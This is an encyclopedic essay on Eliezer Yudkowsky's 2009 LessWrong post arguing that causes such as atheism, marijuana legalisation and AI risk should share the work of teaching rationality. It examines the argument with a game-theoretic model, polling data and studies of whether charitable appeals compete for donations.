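# "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes": Yudkowsky's case for shared rationality outreach

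## The 2009 post and the work it grew out of

"Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes" is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI). He posted it on 29 March 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning that he had started the month before. He argued that many otherwise unrelated causes gain when the public reasons better, because seeing the case for them takes slightly better reasoning than usual. He concluded that their advocates should share the work of teaching people to reason, accept that some of those people will support other causes, and mostly stop arguing in public over which cause is best. His examples were atheism, the legalisation of marijuana and his own cause, AI risk (the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction).

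In a later edition of the essay, in Read the Sequences' *Rationality*, Yudkowsky's organisation appears as the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", but in 2009 it was called the Singularity Institute. MIRI (2013) announced the change on 30 January 2013, after Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference and the institute had agreed to give up a name so similar to the buyer's.

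### Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute

In March 2009 Yudkowsky was 29 and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small charity in the San Francisco Bay Area. He had founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and the three meant to build a superhuman AI themselves. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the purpose they declared on tax forms until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in 2001 they began work on a programming language, Flare, to help build it. They cancelled Flare in 2003.

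Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky changed his mind and came to think that a machine much more intelligent than people would not necessarily follow human morality. On his website he explains the danger using the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself to become smarter, then use that intelligence to improve itself again. He believed that if the first such machine had the wrong goals, people could lose everything they value, so someone had to work out how to give a self-improving program good goals that it would keep before anyone built one.

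Few people worked on this, and it received little money. From 2006 the institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and later added summer interns and a programme for visiting fellows. *SIAI* (2011), an analysis of the institute's tax filings posted on LessWrong by a prospective donor, lists three people who together gave $323,000 in 2007, including $125,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. In early 2011, staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that they still spent only around $500,000 a year.

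### Why he turned to teaching reasoning

The plan to recruit people through rationality is older than LessWrong. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky told a mailing list in April 2003 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. The book was long delayed. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson opened a blog called Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky wrote essays for it daily for about two years. In February 2009 he used those essays, known as the Sequences, as the initial content for LessWrong.

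Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a 2011 interview. He said his long-term goal was still for intelligent life that began with humans to survive and keep its values, and he still thought self-improving AI was the best means. But he had spent years failing to get other people involved, and had concluded that he needed to explain the basics first. He joked that saving the world through AI research could not compete for donations with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens" unless the audience already understood three ideas.

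- *Scope insensitivity* is the failure of concern to grow with the size of a problem. Someone who would give $20 to help a hundred sick children often gives about $20 when the number is ten thousand.
- The *affect heuristic* is the habit of judging facts about a thing by how one feels about it. A person who dislikes nuclear power will tend to rate it as both dangerous and of little use, although the danger and the usefulness are separate questions.
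- *Marginal expected utility* is the good that one more unit of effort or money can be expected to do, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose another $1,000 would either pay for an operation that is certain to save one life, or buy a 1% chance of saving 500. The gamble is worth 0.01 × 500 = 5 lives on average, so it wins. If the people running the gamble already have all the money they can use, the next $1,000 adds nothing there and the operation wins.

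AI risk needed such an audience because the number of lives at stake is too large to feel, a problem in the mathematics of self-modifying software doesn't move people the way a sick kitten does, and the argument for donating rests on a modest chance of an enormous result in a field where hardly anyone works. Still, the diagnosis was convenient for Yudkowsky because it places the fault in the listeners. People may also have stayed away because they found the case for AI risk speculative or badly made, and a lesson on the affect heuristic would not have fixed that. Nothing he said in the interview distinguishes between the two explanations.

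He did offer one piece of evidence: since he had begun explaining the basics, the institute had grown faster and drawn more interesting people. The money supports this only weakly. In *SIAI* the steady rise in donations starts in 2006 and its author credits new large donors. Thiel's first matching campaign, worth $100,000, closed in February of that year, nine months before Overcoming Bias existed. (The same author did expect 2010 to be the best year so far for the number of individual donors, which fits Yudkowsky's account better.)

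He had a stronger case on recruitment. The institute's review of 2009, which Timelines quotes, calls LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reports that many of the visiting fellows first heard of the institute there. Salamon (2009), in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, mentions 15 LessWrong readers who had spent that summer in a shared house in Santa Clara, working on projects to reduce existential risk. Both accounts come from the institute itself, and nobody knows how many people would have come if Yudkowsky had spent the same two years writing about AI.

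### What he meant by "rationality"

Thirteen days before the post on causes, Yudkowsky published a two-part definition of rationality in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*. *Epistemic rationality* is systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, and *instrumental rationality* is systematically achieving one's values, whatever those are. For example, epistemic rationality helps someone form an accurate belief about where a bookcase is, and instrumental rationality helps them use that belief to get the book they want.

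For each part he named a mathematical standard. Beliefs answer to probability theory. Take an experiment in which people read about a man called Bill and rate "Bill plays jazz" as less likely than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz". Every accountant who plays jazz plays jazz, so for any two statements A and B

P(A) ≥ P(A and B),

and the rating is wrong, whatever Bill is like. Actions answer to decision theory, which tells an agent to pick the option with the highest expected utility, as in the $1,000 example above. Nobody can carry out these calculations in full for most real problems. That gap is why Yudkowsky thought there was a craft to teach: people have to learn the particular ways in which human minds go wrong and find habits that correct for them. He also took care to say that none of this meant suppressing emotion in the manner of Mr. Spock from *Star Trek*.

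A *rationalist*, in this usage, is someone who tries to learn and practise the skill. The word does not refer to the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz, or imply that the person has already succeeded. According to *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, members of the movement keep asking to be called "aspiring rationalists", but the phrase is too long to catch on.

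### The sanity waterline

In *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, published earlier in March 2009, Yudkowsky used religion to consider how much such teaching could change what people believe. He is an atheist and thought religion did great harm, but he compared it to a dead canary in a coal mine, a sign of gas that would still be there if the canary were removed. If all religion vanished overnight, he argued, the poor reasoning that had made it possible would remain and keep causing other errors.

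He then proposed a thought experiment in which a teacher gives a course in general methods of reasoning but may never mention religion or hint at it. Five years later, researchers survey the students and a control group, and count how many in each have lost their religion. He asked what the teacher would have to teach for the two numbers to differ.

The control group is needed because plenty of young adults drift away from religion in five years anyway. The ban on the subject rules out ordinary persuasion. If more of the students lose their faith than in the control group, although nobody attacked it, the general skill must be the cause, and it ought to undermine other badly supported beliefs too. The sanity waterline in the title is the general level of reasoning in a population, and as it rises, it submerges the beliefs that depend on poor reasoning one after another.

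The syllabus Yudkowsky had in mind included what counts as evidence and why, Occam's razor (prefer the simpler explanation, other things being equal), resisting pressure to conform, and noticing when one is repeating a stock answer. He suggested phlogiston, the substance chemists once supposed burning things give off, as an example of an explanation that explains nothing. To show how people defend a falsehood, a teacher could play a video of someone questioning a seller of quack medicine. He guessed that nearly all of this would fit into a four-credit undergraduate course with no prerequisites.

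One of Yudkowsky's own examples makes that guess look optimistic. He observed that even Nobel laureates had apparently not absorbed this material, and named two who were religious, the chemist Richard Smalley and the economist Robert Aumann. Aumann is a leading game theorist who proved a well-known theorem about how ideal reasoners should respond to each other's opinions, so he already knew probability well. Either people can know the rules thoroughly without applying them to their deepest commitments, in which case a course that teaches the rules may change little, or religious belief does not depend on the errors Yudkowsky had in mind. A believer would say the second. Yudkowsky called Aumann the "scary" example, so he evidently saw the difficulty, but he reported no trial of the course and no survey.

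### From one target to many causes

The post of 29 March keeps the idea of general teaching and names more causes that would benefit from it, with atheism now only the obvious one. Yudkowsky wrote that supporters of legal marijuana could also wish that people were more honest with themselves about their motives, more aware of *signalling* (taking a position to show others something about oneself) and readier to be moved by unwelcome facts. His own institute was an extreme case of the same need. After years of getting nowhere, he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", meaning he set the original task aside to produce people who could help with it.

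The extension is larger than it looks. In the classroom experiment, better reasoning only has to remove a belief, but to help a cause it has to lead people to adopt one and then give money or time, or at least not stand in the way. The cause also has to be right, or right enough that careful thought favours it, and the advocates of every cause are sure that theirs is. Yudkowsky did not suggest adding questions on drug law or AI to the five-year survey, which would have tested the extension for each cause separately.

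"Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes" belongs to *The Craft and the Community*, the closing sequence of Yudkowsky's essays, which ran through March and April 2009 and dealt with how to build groups that would improve the practice of rationality. He described the sequence as a list of tasks and warnings for whoever tried this later, not a finished recipe. One warning concerned his own readers. He thought the crowd of atheists, libertarians, programmers and science fiction fans they came from was "stunningly bad at coordinating group projects", partly because its members voiced every disagreement and kept quiet when they agreed. In "Church vs. Taskforce", the essay just before the one on causes, he had suggested that rationalists could get some of what churches provide by forming communities around good works. But rationalists do not all care about the same good works, so in the post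 of 29 March he proposed a way for people such as an atheist campaigner and a donor to AI research to get along in one group. He also hoped this would help small causes, whose supporters were few and scattered, because if those supporters also thought of themselves as rationalists, there was a better chance of finding ten of them in any one city.

Yudkowsky's proposal rests on two claims. The first is that causes can share the work of creating rationalists, using common teaching material, if each accepts losing some recruits to the others and gains some of theirs in return. The second is that causes need not compete for a fixed supply of help, because how much people will give depends on how they are asked, so hearing about another cause may lead a person to give more in total.

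One of these can hold without the other. If every person had a fixed amount to give, teaching more people to reason could still enlarge the pool of donors and volunteers, and sharing the cost of the teaching could still make sense. But whatever a new rationalist gave to one cause would be unavailable to the rest, so advocates would find it much harder to keep quiet about their own causes.

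## Why causes might share the work of spreading rationality

Yudkowsky did not number the premises of his case for sharing the work, but it needs these four:

- Some causes take a little more rationality than usual to appreciate.
- People can spread rationality, so effort spent on teaching it produces more people who have it.
- A cause that teaches it loses some of the new supporters to other causes and gains some of theirs.
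- Common teaching material saves each cause the effort of writing its own.

The bargain depends on *value capture*, the share of the benefit from one's work that comes back to oneself or one's own cause. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody can capture all the value they create, and that "trying can have poor side effects". In his example, as printed on Read the Sequences, atheists and opponents of marijuana prohibition each take time to explain the general principle of facing an uncomfortable truth even when it spoils a good rant. Some of the atheists' listeners later apply the principle to drug law, and some of the drug reformers' listeners apply it to religion.

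To share this work, advocates have to stop talking about their own cause while teaching, "even though it is the best cause ever", and they can't treat other causes as rivals for a limited stock of rationalists. In almost every forum they should present their project as a cool thing to do, not as the best use of the next dollar. Anyone who wants to fight over priorities can do so in a specialised venue, such as a subforum. Yudkowsky gave one reason for this rule in his April 2007 blog post, *Marginally Zero-Sum Efforts*, where he argued that past a certain point, calling a problem important only moves resources away from other projects. He doubted, however, that someone whose pet project was teaching salsa could claim to be part of the common work.

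### A model with two causes

Yudkowsky did not estimate how much a cause would gain from the bargain or could gain by breaking it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose causes A and B can each devote a year of one person's work to outreach. If a cause uses that year for direct recruiting, it gains 4 supporters. If it uses the year for teaching rationality, it produces 10 rationalists, of whom 3 back A and 3 back B. The same person may back both causes, and some back neither.

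| | B teaches | B recruits |
|---|---|---|
| A teaches | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
| A recruits | A gets 7, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If both teach, each gets 3 supporters from its own work and 3 from the other's, for a total of 6. If B teaches and A recruits, A gets 4 from recruiting and 3 from B's teaching, for a total of 7. If B recruits, A is still better off recruiting, with 4 instead of 3. B faces the same choice, so two causes that each look after themselves will both recruit and end up with 4, although both could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When many parties share the good, it becomes a commons problem, which the economist Mancur Olson studied at length. According to Michael Nielsen's notes on Olson's book, its central finding is that every member of a group may badly want a shared good and still not act to provide it.

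*Failure in the marketplace of ideas* describes a similar problem for critics of causes. If you persuade people to stop working on something useless, the effort you free up spreads across dozens of other causes, and hardly any of it reaches yours. As a result, far more people hand out brochures for causes than against them.

The dilemma only arises for some numbers. Let *d* be the supporters a cause wins by direct recruiting, *s* its own share from its own teaching, and *t* what it gets from the other cause's teaching. The dilemma needs

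s < d < s + t,

which here is 3 < 4 < 6. If a cause's own share were 5 of the 10 rationalists, teaching would beat recruiting by 5 to 4 whatever the other cause did, and it would teach without any bargain. If direct recruiting won 7, both causes would be right to recruit and forget about teaching.

The Singularity Institute was probably a cause that should teach rationality whether or not other causes did. It had failed for years to interest people directly, so its *d* was low, and Yudkowsky started teaching before any other cause had promised to do the same. A popular cause can win supporters by asking for them, so it has little reason to join, even though it could bring the largest audience.

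Shared teaching material can also remove the dilemma. Suppose ready-made lessons let one unit of effort produce 14 rationalists instead of 10, with 30% of them backing each cause as before. A cause would then gain 4.2 supporters from its own effort, slightly more than it would get from recruiting. Yudkowsky's Sequences already existed, and any group could use them, but it's unclear whether they would work as well on drug reformers as they did on programmers.

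### Getting causes to keep the bargain

Repetition helps. Suppose each cause teaches for as long as the other does, and goes back to recruiting for good if the other lapses. A cause that lapses gets 7 supporters once and 4 in every later round, instead of 6 each time. If *p* is the chance that there will be another round, keeping the bargain pays when

6/(1 − p) ≥ 7 + 4p/(1 − p),

which works out to p ≥ 1/3. That is not much to ask of two organisations that expect to be around for years.

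Sharing the work requires each cause to see what the other is doing, and a campaign can easily call a recruiting talk a rationality class. Yudkowsky knew that the craft of rationality lacked good tests. In *The Craft and the Community*, he compared it to psychotherapy, where, without measurement, people gained prestige by founding new schools and attracting students. A cause can't check whether a partner is really teaching if nobody can measure whether students reason better. As someone pointed out in the discussion of *Effective altruism and free riding*, a cause that believes its partners will never teach has no selfish reason to go on alone.

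Yudkowsky saw the commons problem but thought it "doesn't seem too hard to deal with". If a group refused to share the rationalists it created, or to tell them that other projects existed, the common teaching resources could stop mentioning its project.

In the model, a cause that recruits while the other teaches gets 4 supporters from recruiting and 3 from the other's teaching. Exclusion deters it only if the total falls below the 6 it would get by cooperating, so the spillover has to drop from 3 to less than 2. Whether it drops that far depends on why the new rationalists back the excluded cause. If they back it because the course material mentioned it, the cause will lose most of them when the mention is removed. But if they now reason better and find its case convincing, they will probably come across it anyway, and the teacher can't undo their better reasoning. Yudkowsky expected atheism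 and marijuana legalisation to benefit because better reasoners would see the case for them, and the more right he was about that, the weaker his penalty of exclusion is.

The penalty works better with more causes. Suppose ten causes join on the same terms. If all of them teach, each gets 30 supporters. A single cause that recruits instead gets its 4 plus 3 from each of the other nine, or 31. Exclusion now only has to cost it slightly more than 1 of those 27 spillover supporters, and even a weak effect of being mentioned could do that. (The arithmetic assumes that the average rationalist backs three causes at once.)

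Exclusion is also less effective if friendly groups keep mentioning the offender. Those groups could be excluded too, but in another post from the same sequence Yudkowsky warned against punishing people for failing to punish others, because it can lock a group into arbitrary rules that help nobody. A licence might work better. A reader commenting on *Considerations for growing the pie*, which argues generally for enlarging what everyone shares rather than one's friends' portion, complained that the people who praise this most loudly are often preparing to take everything. The reader's counterexample was free software, where the licence prevents a project leader from shutting out the people who did the work. Rationality lessons could carry a similar condition that whoever uses them must mention the other causes, but it would not affect a group that only recruits, because such a group never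 uses the lessons.

*Considerations for growing the pie* also contains what may be the best answer to the dilemma, which is that you might be wrong about which cause matters most. An advocate who accepts this will put some value on supporters who join other causes. Suppose A values a supporter of B at a fraction *w* of one of its own. A unit of teaching is then worth 3 + 3*w* to A and a unit of recruiting is worth 4, so A should teach whenever *w* is more than 1/3, even if B does nothing in return. Many people who care about the world in general would value supporters of a cause they respect at more than a third of their own. A drug reformer who is also a devout Catholic seems less likely to value three new atheists as highly as one new drug reformer.

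The essay also argues, more strangely, that if the people running A and B think alike, each group can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Suppose A believes B will make the same choice with probability *q*. Teaching then has an expected value of 6q + 3(1 − q), and recruiting has 4q + 7(1 − q), so teaching is better when q is above 2/3. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, because A's choice does not cause B's. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* calls free-riding "surprisingly hard to escape", even with such ideas available.

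Success can also deplete the commons even when every group keeps its word, because the people best able to teach new rationalists are often those the causes most want to hire. *Rationality as an EA cause area* argues that this later happened. It says that AI risk and effective altruism (a movement to find and support the most effective ways of doing good) drew away the people who would otherwise have run rationality projects, and risked destroying the source of their own recruits. The model leaves this out. In a fuller version, each cause would decide how many of its recruits to send back to teach, and would again be tempted to leave the teaching to the others.

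### Whether better reasoning brings people round

So far the model has rested on the assumption that a fixed share of new rationalists will back each cause. There is some evidence that skill in reasoning can push people further towards the side they already favor.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. They measured each person's numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, and then showed them a small table of results from a fictional experiment. Some people saw a table about a new cream for skin rashes, and others saw the same numbers in a table about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column labels so that half of the tables showed the cream or the ban working and half showed the opposite.

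Solving the problem correctly requires comparing rates of improvement. Suppose, in round numbers, that 200 people who used the cream got better and 100 got worse, while among those who did not use it 90 got better and 30 got worse. The improvement rate was 67% with the cream and 75% without it. Looking only at the counts can make the cream look effective, because 200 is more than both 100 and 90.

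The most numerate people did much better than the rest on the skin cream question. Answers to the gun ban question were less accurate and split along political lines, and the split was wider among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that these people used their skill selectively to reach the result that suited their politics. This can make sense for the individual, because one voter's opinion about guns changes no policy, but a voter who disagrees with their own side can lose friends, standing and even work.

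If this is right, a rationality course might give a cause stronger opponents as well as new supporters. In the model, if 3 of the 10 rationalists come to support A, but 2 who already opposed it become much better at opposing it, A's share is worth much less than 3 new supporters.

The finding is disputed. Other researchers have tried the design on new topics, with mixed results. *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), for example, applied it to the risks of climate change. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. The original experiment also compared people who already differed in numeracy and didn't teach them anything, so it cannot show what effect a course would have.

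Yudkowsky had already given a better answer to the experiment than doubting its data. In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, from earlier in March 2009, he recalled a study in which politically opinionated students who knew more about the issues reacted less to evidence against their views, because they had more counterarguments to use against it. He suggested that one could sabotage people's intelligence by teaching them a long list of fallacies without ever telling them to check the arguments they agreed with. "It is dangerous to be half a rationalist," he wrote. By his definition, then, numeracy alone is not rationality, and a proper course would train people to scrutinize their own side's arguments as closely as their opponents'.

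That preserves the premise but requires more of each cause. If a little rationality may be worse than none, a cause can no longer do its part by "spreading a little rationality on the side", as Yudkowsky proposed. Elsewhere in the sequence, he conceded that no theorem guarantees that every step towards ideal reasoning is an improvement.

Kahan and colleagues also pointed out that few factual questions become markers of group loyalty. They expected better reasoners to make better decisions on the rest, such as whether antibiotics work, where Americans don't divide by party. AI risk wasn't a marker of loyalty in 2009, since neither party had a position on it and few voters had heard of it. Religion was close to the opposite case, although Yudkowsky listed atheism as the obvious beneficiary of spreading rationality.

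People who already supported the "rational" causes did not necessarily get there by reasoning well, either. In February 2010 the LessWrong user komponisto, after a discouraging time arguing on the Richard Dawkins Forums, wondered whether support for such causes was any sign of openness to argument. *To what extent does improved rationality lead to effective altruism?* describes a writer whose concern for effective altruism led to an interest in rationality more than the other way round. Yudkowsky's posts did help this writer see the case for maximising expected value, but that idea seemed to need very little of the rest of the craft of rationality. If so, a cause could teach that idea without teaching the rest.

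### Marijuana legalisation as a check

Legal marijuana is the easiest of Yudkowsky's examples to follow up, because LessWrong readers argued about it at the time and pollsters have tracked opinion on it since.

In a 2009 discussion on the site, one participant gave marijuana legalisation as an example of something everyone there supported, and asked anyone who disagreed to speak up. Several did. One thought that prohibition worked rather well in Singapore and that fines could replace prison elsewhere. Another wanted selling the drug to remain a crime because of its effect on users' intelligence. A third guessed that the bans did more harm than good but found it very hard to be confident, and asked whether anyone had run a randomised trial.

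Much of the argument was about the burden of proof. Some readers held that any law without clear evidence for it should be repealed. Others replied that copyright would fail the same test, and that plenty of people who considered themselves rational would ban a thing until someone showed it was safe. Both sides had read much the same essays about evidence, but they still disagreed about what to do when the evidence is thin. Most commenters did favour legalisation, so the example was a reasonable one, but that may have been because the site attracted a libertarian and technical crowd, not because of anything it taught.

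Support for legalizing marijuana then rose from 44% of American adults in 2009 to 58% in 2013 and 70% in 2023, before falling to 64% in 2025, the latest reading, according to Gallup figures reproduced by Pew Research Center (2026). Americans' reasoning is unlikely to have improved enough between 2009 and 2023 to explain the 26-point rise, and LessWrong was far too small to have caused it.

Generational turnover can't be the whole explanation, though one of the 2009 commenters had expected rapid change once slow demographic shifts reached a tipping point. The Marijuana Policy Project's *Polls Show Overwhelming Support for Legalizing Cannabis* reports that 57% of people aged 55 and over supported legalization in 2025, as did 72% of those aged 18 to 34. Everyone in the older group was at least about 39 in 2009, when only 44% of all adults supported it, so many of them have probably changed their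 minds.

Familiarity is a more likely cause. Gallup noted that as support rose by 12 points from 2013 to 2023, use rose too. The share of Americans who said they smoked marijuana went up by 10 points to 17%, and the share who had ever tried it went up by 12 points to 50%. Facts may still have moved people, as Yudkowsky hoped, because they could see what happened when states legalised the drug, but people ordinarily learn this way without a course.

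The recent fall is even harder to explain by how well people reason. Cannabis Business Times' *GOP Support for Cannabis Legalization Dwindles to 40% Under Trump* reports from Gallup's data that Republican support for legalization dropped from 55% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. Over the same two years, as Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, the share of Republicans who saw progress against illegal drugs rose from 12% to 74%. Party loyalty is a simpler explanation for these swings than a sudden change in how well Republicans reason.

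None of this refutes Yudkowsky's claim that a somewhat more rational public would help the cause. He did not say the cause had to wait for one. Legalisation might have come sooner, or with better laws, if more people had thought carefully about it. But 44% of the country already supported legalisation in 2009, so the campaign had good reason to keep recruiting directly and leave the teaching of rationality to others.

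## Whether causes compete for the same money and effort

Advocates who recruit directly ask many of the same people for help, and each has a reason to explain why their own cause deserves it most. Yudkowsky thought this kind of argument could leave less help for everybody.

Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from a guess that most potential supporters are *altruistic akrasics*, people who wish they could bring themselves to do more good than they do. *Akrasia* is the failure to do what one has decided to do. If he is right, these people already want to help, and a proof that one cause beats the others won't get them to act.

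Yudkowsky took the idea from the incoming president of an organisation, though he names neither. By his account, this person had noticed that the organisation had no success telling people "This is the best thing you can do". The X-Prize Foundation, which offers large cash prizes for feats such as private spaceflight, had done very well by telling rich people "Here is a cool thing you can do".

Yudkowsky argued that people can't feel large stakes, so calling a project the "best" adds little motivation. It also makes the advocate's claim harder to prove. To show that a project is worthwhile, an advocate only has to explain what it does, but to show that it is the best, they have to compare it with everything else the listener might support. The comparison can also make people feel worse about what they have already given. Suppose a woman gave $50 to an animal shelter last month and still feels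 good about it. If a campaigner convinces her that the money would have done a hundred times as much good elsewhere, she might switch, or she might feel foolish and give nothing next month.

The X-Prize story is weak evidence for this, because the foundation had rockets and press events to offer as well as a humbler slogan. The other organisation might have done no better by using the word "cool".

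### Money in separate accounts

Yudkowsky himself raised the obvious objection that money is *fungible*. Any dollar can stand in for any other, so a dollar given to one cause can't go to another. He replied that people practise *mental accounting*, which means they sort their money into separate pots in their heads and dislike moving it between them. Giving money from one pot may take much more willpower than giving the same amount from another, and he thought willpower was the resource that is really scarce.

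Suppose a household sets aside $100 a month for charity and $200 for eating out, and gives the whole $100 to a cancer charity. Then a friend tells them about a campaign to change the drug laws. If they think of the campaign as charity, they may give it $40 and cut the cancer charity to $60. If the friend holds a fundraising dinner, they may pay the $40 out of the restaurant money, and the cancer charity still gets its $100. The household spends $300 either way, but total giving rises only in the second case.

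Mental accounting can therefore count against Yudkowsky's argument as well as for it. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) point out that it could fix the supply of donations completely, if people set aside a sum for charity and then divide it up. They also note that American giving has stayed a fairly constant share of income over time, as one would expect if most people did this. Yudkowsky's reply holds only if donations to the new cause come from a different mental account.

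Yudkowsky added that donors like to spread their gifts so that they have less to regret if one cause fails. This is one reason a second appeal might raise the total they give, but one cause can still receive less. For example, a donor who planned to give $100 to one charity might hear about a second and give $60 to each. The total rises by $20, but the first charity loses $40. Its staff will wish the donor hadn't heard about the second charity, unless they also care about that charity's work.

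### What an appeal does to other charities

In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017) studied 107,559 British donors who held charitable giving accounts at the Charities Aid Foundation. The records give the date of every gift from these accounts, to more than 80,000 charities, from June 2009 to July 2014. During that period the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for thirteen large aid charities, launched six national appeals for crises abroad. The researchers compared giving in the twenty weeks after each launch with giving at other times, adjusting for the season, the day of the week and the long-run trend.

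Gifts to the committee and its members were about 70% higher over the twenty weeks. Gifts to all other charities rose by 10% in the first five weeks, fell below normal in the next five, and were unchanged overall. Total giving rose by almost 7%. If the aid charities had gained entirely at the expense of the rest, the rest would have lost 4.5%, and the data rule that out. However, health charities lost about 5%.

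This supports Yudkowsky's argument, with some complications. Just over half of the account holders were among the top tenth of British donors, and the records would not show whether donors cut back on gifts made outside the account. In the version published in 2022, Scharf and colleagues also conclude from a model of donors' behaviour that the "warm glow" of giving to one charity partly replaces that of giving to another. If they are right, charities do compete to satisfy donors, but a strong appeal can raise total giving enough to hide this competition.

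Deryugina and Marx found a similar increase in giving in the United States. They used tax records to study how 327 fatal tornadoes between 2002 and 2017 affected donations by people who lived in the same state but more than 20 miles from the tornado's path. Each additional death raised these people's giving by about $2.2 million. The estimate is rough, with a standard error of $1.09 million, so the true figure could be close to zero or above $4 million. Charities based in the donors' own areas showed no significant loss. In an earlier version of the paper, Deryugina and Marx could reject a substitution rate above 16%, or roughly 16 cents lost for each new dollar. The tax data cover only households that itemise their deductions, which are about 30% of households but give about 84% of individual donations.

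Other researchers have found that charities do take money from each other. Adena and Hager (2025), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, ran a randomised experiment across 7,686 German postal codes. For two weeks in November 2017, Facebook users in two thirds of the postal codes could see fundraising videos for Save the Children, and the rest were the control group. Donations to the charity rose by €17.65 per million inhabitants per day, from a base of €129.30, and each euro spent on the campaign brought in €1.45 by the end of the year. But similar charities lost some donations. No disaster prompted these gifts, so the campaign was more like an ordinary cause's fundraising than a tornado appeal is.

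The more worrying result for a drug reformer is that political donations can fall when charitable donations rise. In *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found that in the six weeks after foreign disasters, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% while political donations fell by 18.8%. (These are percentages of different amounts, so they don't show whether total giving fell.) In a laboratory experiment, the researchers also found that people given information about the importance of charity gave more to charities and less to politics.

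In a 2019 review that Deryugina and Marx quote, the economists Laura Gee and Jonathan Meer called the evidence on whether people have a fixed budget for altruism "decidedly mixed". It is still mixed after the later German experiment. Total donations can clearly rise, at least after a disaster, but some charities may still lose donations when another one asks for money.

All of this evidence is about money rather than effort. A volunteer may find an extra evening by watching less television, but a programmer who went to work for the Singularity Institute was no longer available to a drug reform group. The studies also provide little evidence about small, unfamiliar causes. National broadcasters carried the Disasters Emergency Committee's appeals, banks and post offices collected the money, and donors could see who needed help. AI risk had none of these advantages in 2009.

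The studies also don't test whether arguing about the *best* cause reduces giving, since appealing for earthquake victims doesn't involve telling donors that their last gift was a mistake. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009) mentioned an experiment that comes closer. In 2007 the psychologists Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic taught people that donors tend to give more to one identified victim than to many victims described by statistics. People who had learned this gave less to the identified victim and no more to the victims described by statistics. This fits Yudkowsky's worry well, although the experiment compared ways of presenting victims rather than different causes.

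### The price of not ranking causes

If some causes do far more good per dollar than others, staying silent about priorities can mean that much less good gets done. Suppose donors split $1,000 evenly between two causes, one of which does 1 unit of good per dollar and the other 10. Together they do 500 + 5,000 = 5,500 units. Then suppose the advocates argue in public, which puts some donors off but sends all the remaining money to the better cause. If $600 remains, it does 6,000 units, 500 more than the even split did, despite the lost donations.

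More generally, let the better cause do *r* times as much good per dollar as the other, and let *f* be the fraction of the money that remains after the argument. Ranking the causes does more good when

f > (1 + r)/(2r).

When *r* is 10, giving can fall by up to 45% before saying nothing would have been better, compared with only about 17% when *r* is 1.5.

The formula assumes that the argument always leads donors to the right cause. If it does so only 70% of the time, each remaining dollar does 7.3 units of good on average when *r* is 10, and giving can fall by no more than about 25% before the total good falls too. If the argument is no better than a coin toss, it gains nothing, and any donors it drives away reduce the total good.

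Effective altruists compare causes openly because they believe some are far more effective than others, but their experience suggests that it is hard to argue well about the differences. The head of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, wrote that she was deeply uncertain which cause was most effective, but that people expected her to say poverty because of her job. When organisers asked her to make the case for fighting poverty on a conference panel, against advocates for animals and for reducing existential risk, she disliked the format because it encouraged people to become entrenched and to see "a combat amongst causes". She thought the event in Oxford turned out well in the end. On the panel she argued for building up the movement itself, and in a separate talk she made the best case she could against doing so. People seem more likely to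 find the right answer when debaters argue against their own side, but this requires advocates who are willing to do so.

Yudkowsky also believed the differences were large. In *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately*, which he posted three days after the essay on causes, he guessed that at least a thousand neglected charities could do "orders of magnitude" more good with $10 million than a breast cancer charity could. If *r* is 100, ranking is worthwhile even if it drives away almost half the money.

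That essay advises a new billionaire to buy the good feeling of helping ("fuzzies"), status, and good results (measured in "utilons") separately. For the feeling, the billionaire should find a student about to drop out of college for lack of money and anonymously give her $10,000. For status, they should give $100,000 to a fashionable X-Prize and brag about it for five years. They should then coldly calculate which charity does the most expected good per dollar, and fund it until its returns drop below those of the next charity on the list. This calculated giving should be at least twenty times the spending on fuzzies. Yudkowsky's earlier essay had used the X-Prize as a model of how to ask for support, but this one treats it as a way to buy status, which he calls "essentially unrelated to altruism".

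*Money: The Unit of Caring*, which he posted the day before the advice to billionaires, is also hard to reconcile with his reply about fungibility. Yudkowsky calls money the common currency of caring and argues that a lawyer who volunteers for an hour at a soup kitchen would do more good by working an extra hour and paying someone else to serve soup for five hours. A person would behave this way if money were fungible to them and willpower didn't matter. But he also admits that spending money hurts more than volunteering, and he accepts volunteering as a way for the lawyer to stay motivated, as long as the lawyer also donates.

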